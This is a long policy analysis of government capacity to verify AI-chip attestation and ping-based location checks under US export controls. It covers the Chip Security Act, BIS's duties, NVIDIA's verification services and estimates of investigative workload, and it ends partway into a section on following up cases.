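# Government technical capacity to run attestation checks on AI chips

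## What it takes to check an AI chip's attestation

In attestation, a chip signs statements about itself with a secret key and another party checks them. Many of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models already support it. NVIDIA, the leading designer of such chips, offers attestation mainly for confidential computing, where a customer wants proof that a machine is genuine and unmodified before trusting it with sensitive data.

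Governments have a different use for attestation, which is to help enforce export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers these controls, cannot reliably tell where a chip ends up after it is sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes that chips show their rough location by answering timed signals from trusted servers. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would turn similar ideas into law.

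A signed statement has no effect until someone collects it, checks it and acts on the result. Following a single check is the easiest way to see how much skill and labour this takes.

### One check from start to finish

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the vocabulary that engineers use for the parties to attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published it, but only as an informational document. It describes an architecture and does not specify a protocol, so an agency could not order a verifier built to RFC 9334 and expect it to work with any chip on the market.

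In this vocabulary, the chip's signed statements are evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party acts on that result. For export controls, the relying party is BIS or its counterpart abroad. The manufacturer usually supplies an endorsement, which is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. It usually also supplies reference values, the known-good measurements of firmware and software with which the verifier compares the evidence. A single organisation can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA, for example, endorses its chips, publishes their reference values and runs a hosted verifier.

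Attestation starts in the factory, where each chip is given a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The manufacturer can generate the pair elsewhere and copy the secret key into the chip, but it then has to protect that key until it is in the chip. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own pair, so that the secret key never leaves it. Even then, Birkholz and colleagues warn, the factory has to make sure that the public key it endorses came from the chip and not from an attacker. The endorsement is a certificate. NVIDIA (2023) publishes a root certificate and two levels of intermediate certificates for its devices, and a verifier that trusts the root can follow the signatures from there to a particular chip.

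When a verifier wants to check that chip, perhaps years later, it sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The chip includes the nonce in its report and signs the report, so the verifier knows the signature was made after the request. Without the nonce, the owner could record one good report and replay it indefinitely. The rest of the report consists of measurements, which are in effect fingerprints of the chip's code and settings. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, they cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up and while running, and the driver's microcode, along with some signed proprietary data.

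The verifier then works through a series of tests. In the order that a person would naturally take them, the main ones in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* are these:

1. The nonce in the report matches the one that the verifier sent.
2. The signature on the report is valid under the key in the chip's certificate.
3. The certificate chain belongs to NVIDIA, no certificate in it has expired, and the firmware identity in the certificate matches the report.
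4. Nobody has revoked any certificate in the chain. (Revocation means declaring that a key or certificate must no longer be trusted.)
5. The verifier can fetch the reference values for that exact driver and firmware version, NVIDIA's signature on them is good, and they match the measurements.

The verifier also records whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled on the chip. It outputs an overall pass or fail, along with the individual findings. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the hosted verifier describes this output as a signed token in an industry-standard format that other software can read.

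Some outcomes need judgement, such as when NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold. The verifier then attaches a warning, and someone must have decided beforehand how to treat it. Birkholz and colleagues call such rules an appraisal policy. The verifier needs one policy for evidence, and the relying party needs another for the verifier's results.

The result can reach the agency (the relying party) by two routes. In the "passport" arrangement, the chip's owner obtains a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the agency. In the "background-check" arrangement, the owner sends raw evidence to the agency, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the result. Either way, the agency has to check only the verifier's signature and does not need to understand how any chip works internally.

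None of the tests NVIDIA lists checks a chip's location. The hosted service does collect IP addresses along with each chip's unique identity, but IAPS counts IP address lookup among the methods that a determined cheater can easily defeat, so checking location requires another method.

### Timing the reply

Ping-based location verification, sometimes called delay-based, times a chip's signed replies to servers at known locations to set an upper limit on how far the chip can be from each one. This works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre.

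Suppose a landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends a chip a nonce and gets the signed reply back 10 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel out and back, so each leg took 5 milliseconds at most:

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × (10 ms ÷ 2) = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server. The IAPS formula uses the one-way time, so entering a round-trip time gives twice the correct radius. In the basic version of the scheme, the measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, and each millisecond of that adds 100 km to the radius.

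IAPS uses real network timings to show how a chip's response time can limit where it might be. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of the landmark and, on IAPS's map, outside China. A chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 km, too large to rule China out. A slow reply is almost no evidence of a chip's location, because congestion or an indirect route can also cause the delay. A chip in Tokyo on a congested line could take just as long as the one in Shanghai. By IAPS's figures, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai averages about 356 milliseconds, slightly more than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

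Because of this asymmetry, an owner who delays the replies only widens the circle and loses the proof that the chip is somewhere permitted. Speeding replies up is the more serious attack. IAPS worries about dark fibre, private cable that an adversary can lease to avoid congestion and roundabout routing. This is a real problem for schemes that subtract typical network delays to draw a tighter circle, but much less of one for the plain bound above, because light in a leased cable still travels at 200 km per millisecond. Radio and laser links can beat that speed. A cautious verifier could instead assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which nobody can beat. But the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow to 1,400 km, enough to include Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka. IAPS's trials suggested that with this stricter figure, chips in permitted places might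 fail the check more than half the time.

Nearby locations are even harder to tell apart. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdańsk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply came back within 1 millisecond, including the time taken to sign it.

Strictly speaking, the timing locates the secret key rather than the chip. If someone extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Osaka can answer for the chip while the chip runs elsewhere. The verifier also cannot learn from the timing who is using the chip over a network from another country. A chip that is switched off, in a crate or on a ship sends no reply, so the method cannot locate chips while they are being smuggled. The verifier can detect a diverted chip only after someone connects it to a network, or by noticing that a chip that should be running is not replying. A chip may also fail to reply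 for innocent reasons, such as a repair, a closed network or a bankrupt data centre.

### The standing jobs behind the check

The check itself takes seconds of machine time. Around it sits work that never finishes.

| Job | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Recording which key belongs to which chip, who bought it and where it should be | Any competent party, starting from the manufacturer's list of chips |
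| Verifier software | Writing, testing and updating the program that checks evidence | Any competent party |
| Reference values | Producing and signing known-good measurements for every firmware and driver release | The manufacturer |
| Revocation | Withdrawing trust in keys and answering queries about their status | The manufacturer for its own certificates; anyone can keep an extra blocklist |
| Landmark servers | Placing, securing and calibrating servers near the chips | Any competent party, once the manufacturer has given the chip software that answers |
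| Protection of signing keys | Guarding the keys that sign certificates, reference values and results | Each holder of a key, the manufacturer above all |
| Round-the-clock operations | Keeping every service reachable and repairing it when it fails | Whoever runs the service |
| Investigation of failures | Finding out why a chip failed or fell silent | Any competent party, with the manufacturer's help on faults in the chip |

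The registry matters because a smuggled chip would pass all five tests above. It is a genuine chip with a valid certificate, and it can run NVIDIA's own firmware. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, but an endorsement shows only who made them. For export control, an agency would also need each chip's buyer and declared location, which it would keep in the registry. Without a registry, nobody would notice a chip that had never reported.

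NVIDIA controls the reference values more than any other part of attestation, because it generates them while building each driver and firmware version. A government laboratory could buy a chip and record its measurements, but it would learn only what the normal values look like. NVIDIA is best placed to judge whether the firmware that produces them is sound. Access to the values is less of an obstacle, since anyone can query NVIDIA's service for reference values and endorsements, according to the wiki of the IETF, the task force behind RFC 9334.

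Organisations other than NVIDIA already check attestation evidence from its chips. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, can examine this evidence with its own locally deployed component, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the same arrangement for customers who check their chips on their own premises. A government verifier built this way would reach its own verdicts but would still depend on NVIDIA for the reference values and certificate status.

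NVIDIA's *Integration Options* compares the ways to check a chip's attestation. The hosted service scores lowest for operational complexity and local control, and Trust Outpost, which customers run themselves, scores highest on both. The local verifier falls between them. NVIDIA says it has "zero network dependencies after setup", but the same comparison rates its network dependency as medium. The medium rating fits the documented calls to NVIDIA's servers better.

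Trust Outpost comes closest to what a cautious agency might want. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, it keeps local copies of reference values and revocation data and suits networks with no outside connection, but access requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Any other serious government use of NVIDIA's tools would probably require an agreement too, since NVIDIA bars customers from using the research and development version of its attestation services in production.

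Local copies also go out of date. In the sample exchange in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the revocation service, a "good" response is valid for 24 hours. If that is typical, a verifier that lost contact with NVIDIA would be using expired revocation data by the next day. The certificate of the server that gave the response lasts three years, until 31 October 2026, and responses will stop verifying if nobody replaces it by then. The verifier's software also has to be kept up to date. NVIDIA's *Releases* page for the service lists an August 2025 change to how clients identify themselves that was incompatible with earlier versions. A verifier whose staff missed the notice could have started failing chips that should have passed.

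Landmark servers are ordinary machines. IAPS thinks several dozen would cover the world, with a few on each distant continent and a denser group near China and Russia, and estimates that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million for several years. Keeping it secure is harder. IAPS cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Stolen signing keys would do more damage. A thief could use the manufacturer's keys to endorse chips that do not exist, or the verifier's keys to issue passes without any check.

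Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as one way attestation fails, along with bad evidence and a result that the relying party rejects. When the verifier is down, neither honest owners nor smugglers can pass. The harm depends on the grace period, which is how long a chip may go without a successful check before anything happens. A one-month grace period would cover most outages, but it would also let a smuggler's chips go a month without passing a check.

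Software helps least with investigating failed checks. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists time-outs, missing reference files and network faults as causes of failure, none of which is a sign of smuggling. Staff have to separate these failures from the few that do suggest smuggling, call the chip's owner, and sometimes send someone to look at the rack. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that chip governance should follow the model of nuclear safeguards and aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. That seems right as engineering, but it means that inspectors have to go and look for those signs.

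### Capacity, authority and independence

Capacity here means the staff, skills, systems and money to perform a task. An agency may have the capacity to keep a registry but not to maintain verifier software, so capacity is better judged task by task than for the agency as a whole.

Legal authority is the right to perform the task and to make others comply, such as by demanding evidence from a chip's owner or penalising one who refuses. Independence is freedom from the interests of parties that the check might embarrass. An agency can have technical capacity, legal authority or independence without the other two. A legislature can give an export control office full authority over chip location without giving it any more engineers. A national laboratory may have excellent cryptographers but no power to demand reports, and its budget may depend on a ministry that wants chip exports to grow.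 A new watchdog with no ties to industry may lack both engineers and legal powers.

NVIDIA has more capacity for this work than anyone, since it already does most of it. But it cannot fine an exporter, and it earns its money from the sales that a strict verifier would question. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think government bodies are more likely to pursue safety free of commercial incentives. That is plausible as far as commerce goes, but governments have trade deals and alliances to protect, and none would welcome a finding that chips had leaked through a friendly country. IAPS left open whether manufacturers or an agency such as BIS should do the verifying.

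The engineers who designed the architecture did not expect every relying party to be able to verify attestations. An October 2024 IETF draft by Birkholz, Fossati and others, which appears in Potaroo's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, calls that expectation unrealistic and assigns the work to a verifier. An agency that uses a verifier needs far less: the verifier's public key, a policy for interpreting results, people to act on the bad ones, and grounds for trusting the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party can first have the verifier attest to its own software, and NVIDIA says its hosted service runs in a protected environment that supports attestation. To check that claim itself, the agency would need some of the skills it had hoped to leave to others.

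## What US law would ask the government to do

In March 2024 BIS took the position that it would not mandate tracking of AI chips. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require something close to tracking. As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not law but was close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland reports for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval negotiators needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

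Negotiators had yet to publish the final wording. The newest complete text is Representative Bill Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which proposed on 28 June to add the Act to the House's defence bill. Eastland's sources say the final changes were minimal. But the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March differs from Huizenga's in two places that affect how much BIS would have to do, and the final bill could follow either.

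### The duties and their deadlines

The Act's main clause orders the Secretary of Commerce to require, within one year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. The Act covers only data-centre chips and exempts those in the United States. On a natural reading, a chip already abroad when the rule takes effect would also be exempt until someone moved it to another country or transferred it to another owner.

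| Duty | Who performs it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess possible mechanisms and report to Congress | Commerce, consulting other departments | 210 days after enactment |
| Propose regulations | Commerce | 270 days after enactment |
| Issue the final rule and require a mechanism | Commerce | One year after enactment |
| Install the mechanism, or arrange audits or company statements | Chip designers, exporters or owners, as the rule decides | Set by the rule |
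| Tell BIS when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion, or when there is evidence of tampering | Whoever the rule names, if Commerce includes this duty | After a "reasonable time" for checks and repairs |
| Verify chips' ownership and location | Commerce, if it chooses | None |
| Keep a record of each chip's location and end user | Commerce, if it chooses | None |
| Supply information for that record | Anyone from the designer to the distributor, if Commerce demands it | Set by Commerce |
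| Assess improvements and report to Congress | Commerce, consulting other departments | Two years after enactment, then yearly for three years |
| Compare foreign chips with American ones | Commerce | Every year |

Huizenga's text mentions BIS only as the recipient of failure reports. In practice, BIS would carry out most of the Secretary's duties because it is the department's export control agency.

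The text provides no money for these duties, but Congress normally funds agencies through separate spending bills. Until Congress provides that funding, BIS would have to pay for its share out of its existing budget, and companies would pay for theirs. Commerce must analyse the costs of the mechanisms, but no clause specifically requires an estimate of what the government would spend on checking them.

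The Act's first version, the Senate bill on the U.S. Congress website, gave the Secretary 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted" with location verification. By August 2025, a version in the files of the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year. Under the June 2026 text, even the first report would be due more than 180 days after the Act became law. If that happens in December 2026, Commerce's report would be due in July 2027, its proposed rule in September and the requirement itself in December.

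Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calls these periods far too long and suspects industry pressure, but disclaims any legal expertise. A year would be short, though, for an agency that had to build a verification service from nothing. Commerce would have about 95 days between the proposed and final rules to read comments and make changes. It could only require techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, which favours techniques companies already have. NVIDIA has moved to provide one. Eastland reports that, days before Scott gave his approval, NVIDIA announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

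The May 2025 text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, gave Commerce one year to assess additional mechanisms. The June text allows two years, then up to two more before Commerce requires any improvements it chooses. Rehman calculates that better mechanisms might therefore not be compulsory until four years after enactment.

### What each mechanism demands of BIS

Huizenga's text names three mechanisms and lets the Secretary approve others. The Secretary can also vary the requirement by region and company. For example, Commerce could accept a written statement from a large American cloud company in Ireland but demand timed replies from a small data centre in Malaysia. The kind of staff BIS needs will depend on these choices.

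Periodic on-site audits or inventories need people who can travel, get into a data centre and check the chips in the racks against a list. Almost none of this work requires cryptographic skill, although a signed report from each chip would be harder to fake than a serial number on a label. Rehman objects to the word "periodic", because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment out. Owners who have diverted chips are more likely to borrow others to fill the empty slots. Short-notice visits would help against both. The text does not specify who carries out the audits, so BIS could send its own officers or rely on accredited auditors.

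The second option is a company's own statement that all its chips are accounted for. The text calls these statements "attestations", but the chips themselves do not sign them. They can come from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or any other entity that the Secretary finds reliable. Before accepting statements from an American company, the Secretary must determine that it "verifiably certifies" its continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. Lawyers and compliance analysts would have to decide what counts as secure control and notice when a company had lost it. The text sets no such test for the other entities, so BIS would have to devise one.

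Only ping-based location verification needs the systems described in the previous section. The text requires a "trusted landmark server" and secure software or firmware, but it doesn't specify who runs the server or who must trust it. If BIS ran the service, it would need network engineers, protected signing keys and staff on call at night. If NVIDIA ran it, BIS would still need a few people who could test whether the distances were accurate and tell whether a failed check meant smuggling or a slow network connection.

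Any other mechanism qualifies only if the Secretary decides that it can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. A vendor with a new product would presumably bring its own test results, and Commerce would need someone who could find any flaws in them.

An agency short of engineers could therefore comply with the Act by choosing audits and company statements. Huizenga's June text makes this easier than the committee's version did. The March wording that Rehman quotes obliged the Secretary to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text ties the duty to the recommendations in Commerce's own report, so if Commerce recommended modest mechanisms, it would only have to require modest ones.

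### If companies do the proving

Supporters describe the Act as placing a duty on industry. *Action Alert* (2026), by the advocacy group FDD Action, urges members of Congress to vote for the Act and says chip manufacturers would implement the technical measures that detect and prevent smuggling. On this account, companies would prove where the chips are, and the government would need little new capacity.

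The text partly supports this. It does not require Commerce to run a verifier or a landmark server, and it allows but does not oblige Commerce to verify locations itself. The requirements cannot apply to a company that only fabricates chips, so they would apply to NVIDIA, which designs them, rather than to its contract manufacturers. But the text does not assign the proving to companies either. It orders the Secretary to require a mechanism and leaves the division of labour to the rule.

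Even if the rule gives companies the whole technical job, BIS would still have to write the standard for them to meet, decide which companies are reliable, receive the failure reports, work out which of those point to smuggling, and investigate and punish the smugglers. Commerce would also have to produce its reports to Congress. Much of this work requires people who understand how the servers can give wrong results, though very little of it requires running them.

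BIS would also need a chip registry to interpret the failure reports, because it would receive no reports on chips that passed or chips that nobody was checking. The Act lets Commerce keep such a registry but does not require it. Rehman thinks it should be required, which seems right for this purpose.

BIS might not receive even the failure reports. In March the committee's text called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, but under Huizenga's text the rule "may include" one. If the final bill keeps "may" and Commerce does not require reporting, companies could run every check themselves and BIS would learn of a failure only if someone volunteered the information.

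### The industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said of the measures, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

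Foster admits that NVIDIA put none of this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it. A sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence. The Fleet Intelligence announcement makes Foster's account more believable, but tracking a cooperative customer's chips does not prove that the software can catch a customer who cheats. The association's objection also applies to only part of the Act. On-site inventories are feasible and not new, and the Act allows Commerce to rely on them.

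The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that because the same chips are sold in America and allied countries, an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism could locate or even disable chips in sensitive government and military systems. Huizenga's text addresses this in its rules of construction, under which nothing directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Those rules limit what Commerce must demand, but they don't make the software safe, so somebody would have to test it before millions of dollars' worth of chips depended on it.

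A note in a New York University law journal faults the Act for vague wording and weak enforcement. The June text partly supports the first complaint, because it leaves Commerce to define "feasible and appropriate", "reasonable time" and "significant confidence". The sponsors' remedy is to require Commerce to ask the public which companies the reporting duty should cover and how those companies should share information securely. That may well produce a clearer rule, but it also moves the hard technical drafting from Congress to BIS.

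Any breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law, which carries civil and criminal penalties. Those penalties are serious enough, but violators would face them only if BIS learns of a diversion, so the change from "includes" to "may include" matters more than the size of the fine.

Commerce can also waive any of the requirements, but only if the Secretary finds an undue burden on US competitiveness, an inconsistency with national security, and foreign competition that existing export control powers have failed to address. Congress must then get 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. A shortage of staff is not a permitted reason for a waiver.

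### A rule that a location check cannot test

While Congress was still negotiating over rules on the location of chips, BIS introduced a rule on who uses them, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government had already said it would not enforce. In its place, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to data centres serving companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

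The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. An H100, NVIDIA's leading data-centre chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related companies. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS takes comments, which are due by 18 January 2027.

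Ping-based checks could help enforce the country licences by showing that a chip licensed for Malaysia has not moved to Shanghai, but they would not help enforce the limit on remote computing. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Every chip would pass because it is in its licensed location and runs genuine firmware, even though the limit is meant to control this kind of rental.

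Locating the customer as well would not solve this, because the company in Singapore is in fact there, and the rule depends on where its parent has its headquarters. To find a breach, an investigator needs the rental contracts, each customer's ownership records and some measure of the computing power each customer received. A chip's attestation evidence contains none of these. At most, the location check can confirm that the chips are in the building, so the investigator knows whose customer list to ask for.

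BIS therefore also needs skills closer to a bank's checks on its customers than to cryptography. Demand for these skills may grow. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which is set to pass in the same defence bill, also contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

### From reporting to permission

Foster has also announced a proposal under which advanced chips would check for a valid licence before operating and would not work without one. By contrast, a chip that fails its location check under the Chip Security Act keeps running. Its owner gets time to investigate or repair the fault, and BIS may eventually receive a report.

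This would let BIS make a smuggled chip useless without finding it, provided that the smuggler could not bypass the check. Investigators would also no longer need to work out why a chip had stopped responding, since it could not renew its licence and would eventually stop running. The rule on remote computing would remain just as hard to enforce, because a licence held in the chip would not show who owned the customer.

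The drawback is that the government, or whoever issued licences on its behalf, would become part of the daily operation of every covered chip. The issuer would have to sign and renew licences on time for as long as the chips were in use, guard the signing key and settle disputes within hours. If the licensing service broke down for longer than the grace period, honest customers' chips would stop working, whereas a breakdown in a reporting service would leave a gap in BIS's records.

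The Chip Security Act would not set up licence checks. Nothing in Huizenga's text directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than a ban because it limits what the Act compels and leaves other powers unchanged. To require licence checks, the Secretary would need either a new law or a broad reading of the clause on other mechanisms.

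## How much work the checks create

Some chips will fail the checks no matter who runs them, and someone has to find out why. The following example uses illustrative round numbers, not measurements, to show roughly how much labour that takes.

A verifier that checked two million chips abroad once a day would run an average of about 23 checks a second, which a few ordinary servers can handle. Even if every owner scheduled the check for the same hour, the load would be only about 560 a second.

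Now suppose that 0.1% of the checks fail for innocent reasons. Each day, 2,000 chips raise an alert. Staff can treat chips that fail together at one site as a single case, so at 100 chips per site they have 20 cases a day, or about 7,300 a year:

cases per year = chips × share failing each day × 365 ÷ chips per case

The machines barely notice this workload, but an office with a dozen investigators would struggle with it.

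### How many chips, and how many failures

Public figures give only loose support for a fleet of two million chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which leaves about a quarter abroad. If chips were distributed the same way as compute, two million abroad would imply eight million worldwide. But one new chip can do the work of several old ones, so the share of compute abroad is a poor guide to the number of chips there. The quarter abroad also includes China, where many of the chips are Chinese-made or smuggled and would never be enrolled.

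The fleet would start smaller because the Chip Security Act would probably leave out most chips already abroad. NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that no outside party has checked this figure and that NVIDIA gave no total to compare it with. With 100,000 chips and the same failure rate and grouping, the example produces one case a day.

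The workload is proportional to fleet size. The other two inputs are harder to estimate, so the table shows the yearly number of cases for different values of both, with the fleet fixed at two million chips.

| Innocent failures each day | 10 chips per case | 100 chips per case | 1,000 chips per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (200 chips) | 7,300 | 730 | 73 |
| 0.1% (2,000 chips) | 73,000 | 7,300 | 730 |
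| 1% (20,000 chips) | 730,000 | 73,000 | 7,300 |

A tenfold change in either input has the same effect in the calculation, but the verifier can reduce random failures with almost no extra work by repeating the check. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, a second attempt would leave two failures a day across the fleet. Real failures are rarely independent, though. A chip behind a broken router will fail the second attempt too, along with every other chip behind that router. The failures that remain after retries are therefore mostly faults that affect many chips at once, and staffing depends on whether the verifier's software can trace 1,000 alerts to one broken router.

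The number of cases also depends on how long faults last. The example treats each day's 2,000 failures as new. If the same chips stayed down for ten days at a time, only 200 would be new each day, and the yearly total would fall to 730 cases. A longer grace period also reduces the total, because an outage that ends within it never becomes a case.

For location checks, a failure rate of 0.1% could be far too low. IAPS's trials suggested that more than half of checks would fail under the strictest distance limit. That would mean over a million alerts a day, too many to manage under any plausible grouping. The verifier could reduce failures by pinging each chip many times and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. But a chip too far from its nearest landmark server would still fail every day until someone installed a closer server. An agency would therefore want to measure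 the failure rate in a pilot before deciding how many people to hire.

### Why alerts come in batches

Broken chips would account for few of the alerts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, IAPS, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, owners of two million chips would replace about 9,000 a year, or 25 a day. Even if every replacement raised an alert because nobody had updated the chip registry, replacements would cause little more than 1% of the 2,000 daily alerts.

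Most of the rest would probably come from networks, software and planned maintenance, which affect many chips together. A data centre that switched off 10,000 chips for work on its power supply would alone produce as many alerts as five ordinary days. If NVIDIA released a driver and the verifier's copy of the reference values was out of date, honest customers' chips on several continents could fail their checks on the same morning. When one of the verifier's own landmark servers breaks, every chip that relies on it fails at once.

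An attacker could also cause a batch deliberately. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of the Chip Security Act from a free-market think tank, warns that attackers could flood landmark servers with traffic to knock them offline, or tamper with network delays. Such an attack would be most useful to a smuggler on the day they moved a few thousand chips.

Grouping alerts into one case keeps a batch manageable, but staff can close the case too early. Suppose 10,000 chips at one site go silent during maintenance and 9,800 come back. If staff close the case because the site is online again, they overlook the 200 chips that are still silent, the only ones worth investigating. To identify those chips, the verifier has to compare the keys that returned with the keys that went missing, which requires an accurate registry.

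### What a silent chip means

A smuggler has little reason to let a diverted chip answer the landmark servers. A reply from Shenzhen would arrive too late to prove that the chip was still in Kuala Lumpur, and it might give investigators an internet address. Disconnecting the chip is easier, so the most common sign of smuggling would be a missing reply, which is also what the most common network fault produces.

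Staff can tell some of these cases apart without a site visit. If chips belonging to other customers of the same internet provider have also stopped responding, the network is the likely cause. If one owner's chips have not responded for a month while its neighbours' chips respond every day, someone should call the owner. An owner's explanation is easy to get but easy to invent, so it settles a case only when something else supports it, such as a repair invoice or a notice from the power company.

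Investigators can still be left uncertain when a chip does respond. In October 2026 Lava, a security firm, found 32 of NVIDIA's B300 chips through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports Lava's caveats that a proxy could have routed the traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish any violation. Although Lava had exact model names and unique device identifiers, outsiders still did not know where the chips were or how they had got there.

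The checks can also pass a chip that is in the wrong place, which creates no work because nobody hears about the error. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested whether reply times from public internet servers could rule out false claims about where a rented chip was. The timings placed the chip only on the right continent, and they failed to rule out one wrong location in northern Europe until the researchers added other network evidence. A dedicated landmark network should do much better. It would still be accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, reported by Voltgrid News. At that accuracy, a chip moved from a licensed data centre to an unlicensed one across town would keep passing.

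### How many alerts would be real

If almost every alert were false, investigators would soon stop taking them seriously. The share of alerts that are real depends on how much smuggling there is, which people dispute.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 600 a day. If all these chips had belonged to the fleet in the example and each had raised one alert, nearly a quarter of the alerts would have been real.

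NVIDIA's account implies far fewer diverted chips. A spokesperson said that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", but The Vanguard USA, which reported the statement, doesn't explain what the percentage is a share of. On a generous reading, it is half a percent of two million chips a year. That would mean 10,000 diverted chips a year, or about 27 a day, and roughly one alert in 75 would be real.

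The higher estimate deserves more weight. Court cases include only what investigators have already found, and *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, finds that indictments and news investigations alone point to diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. These figures measure computing power rather than the number of chips, so they do not convert directly into alerts, but they are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's description of smuggling as "a nonfactor".

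Even one real alert in 75 would be useful. If real alerts grouped into cases the same way as false ones, investigators handling 20 cases a day would see about two real ones a week. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that an imperfect check could still help BIS by giving it an early signal of suspicious activity. That seems right if BIS has people free to act on it.

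### Following up a case

A ping scheme reports a result but does not act on it. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that existing schemes report only whether a chip is inside its authorised region and leave enforcement to the exporter, the regulator or a physical inspection. The paper proposes locating chips with 5G signals and building enforcement into the hardware.

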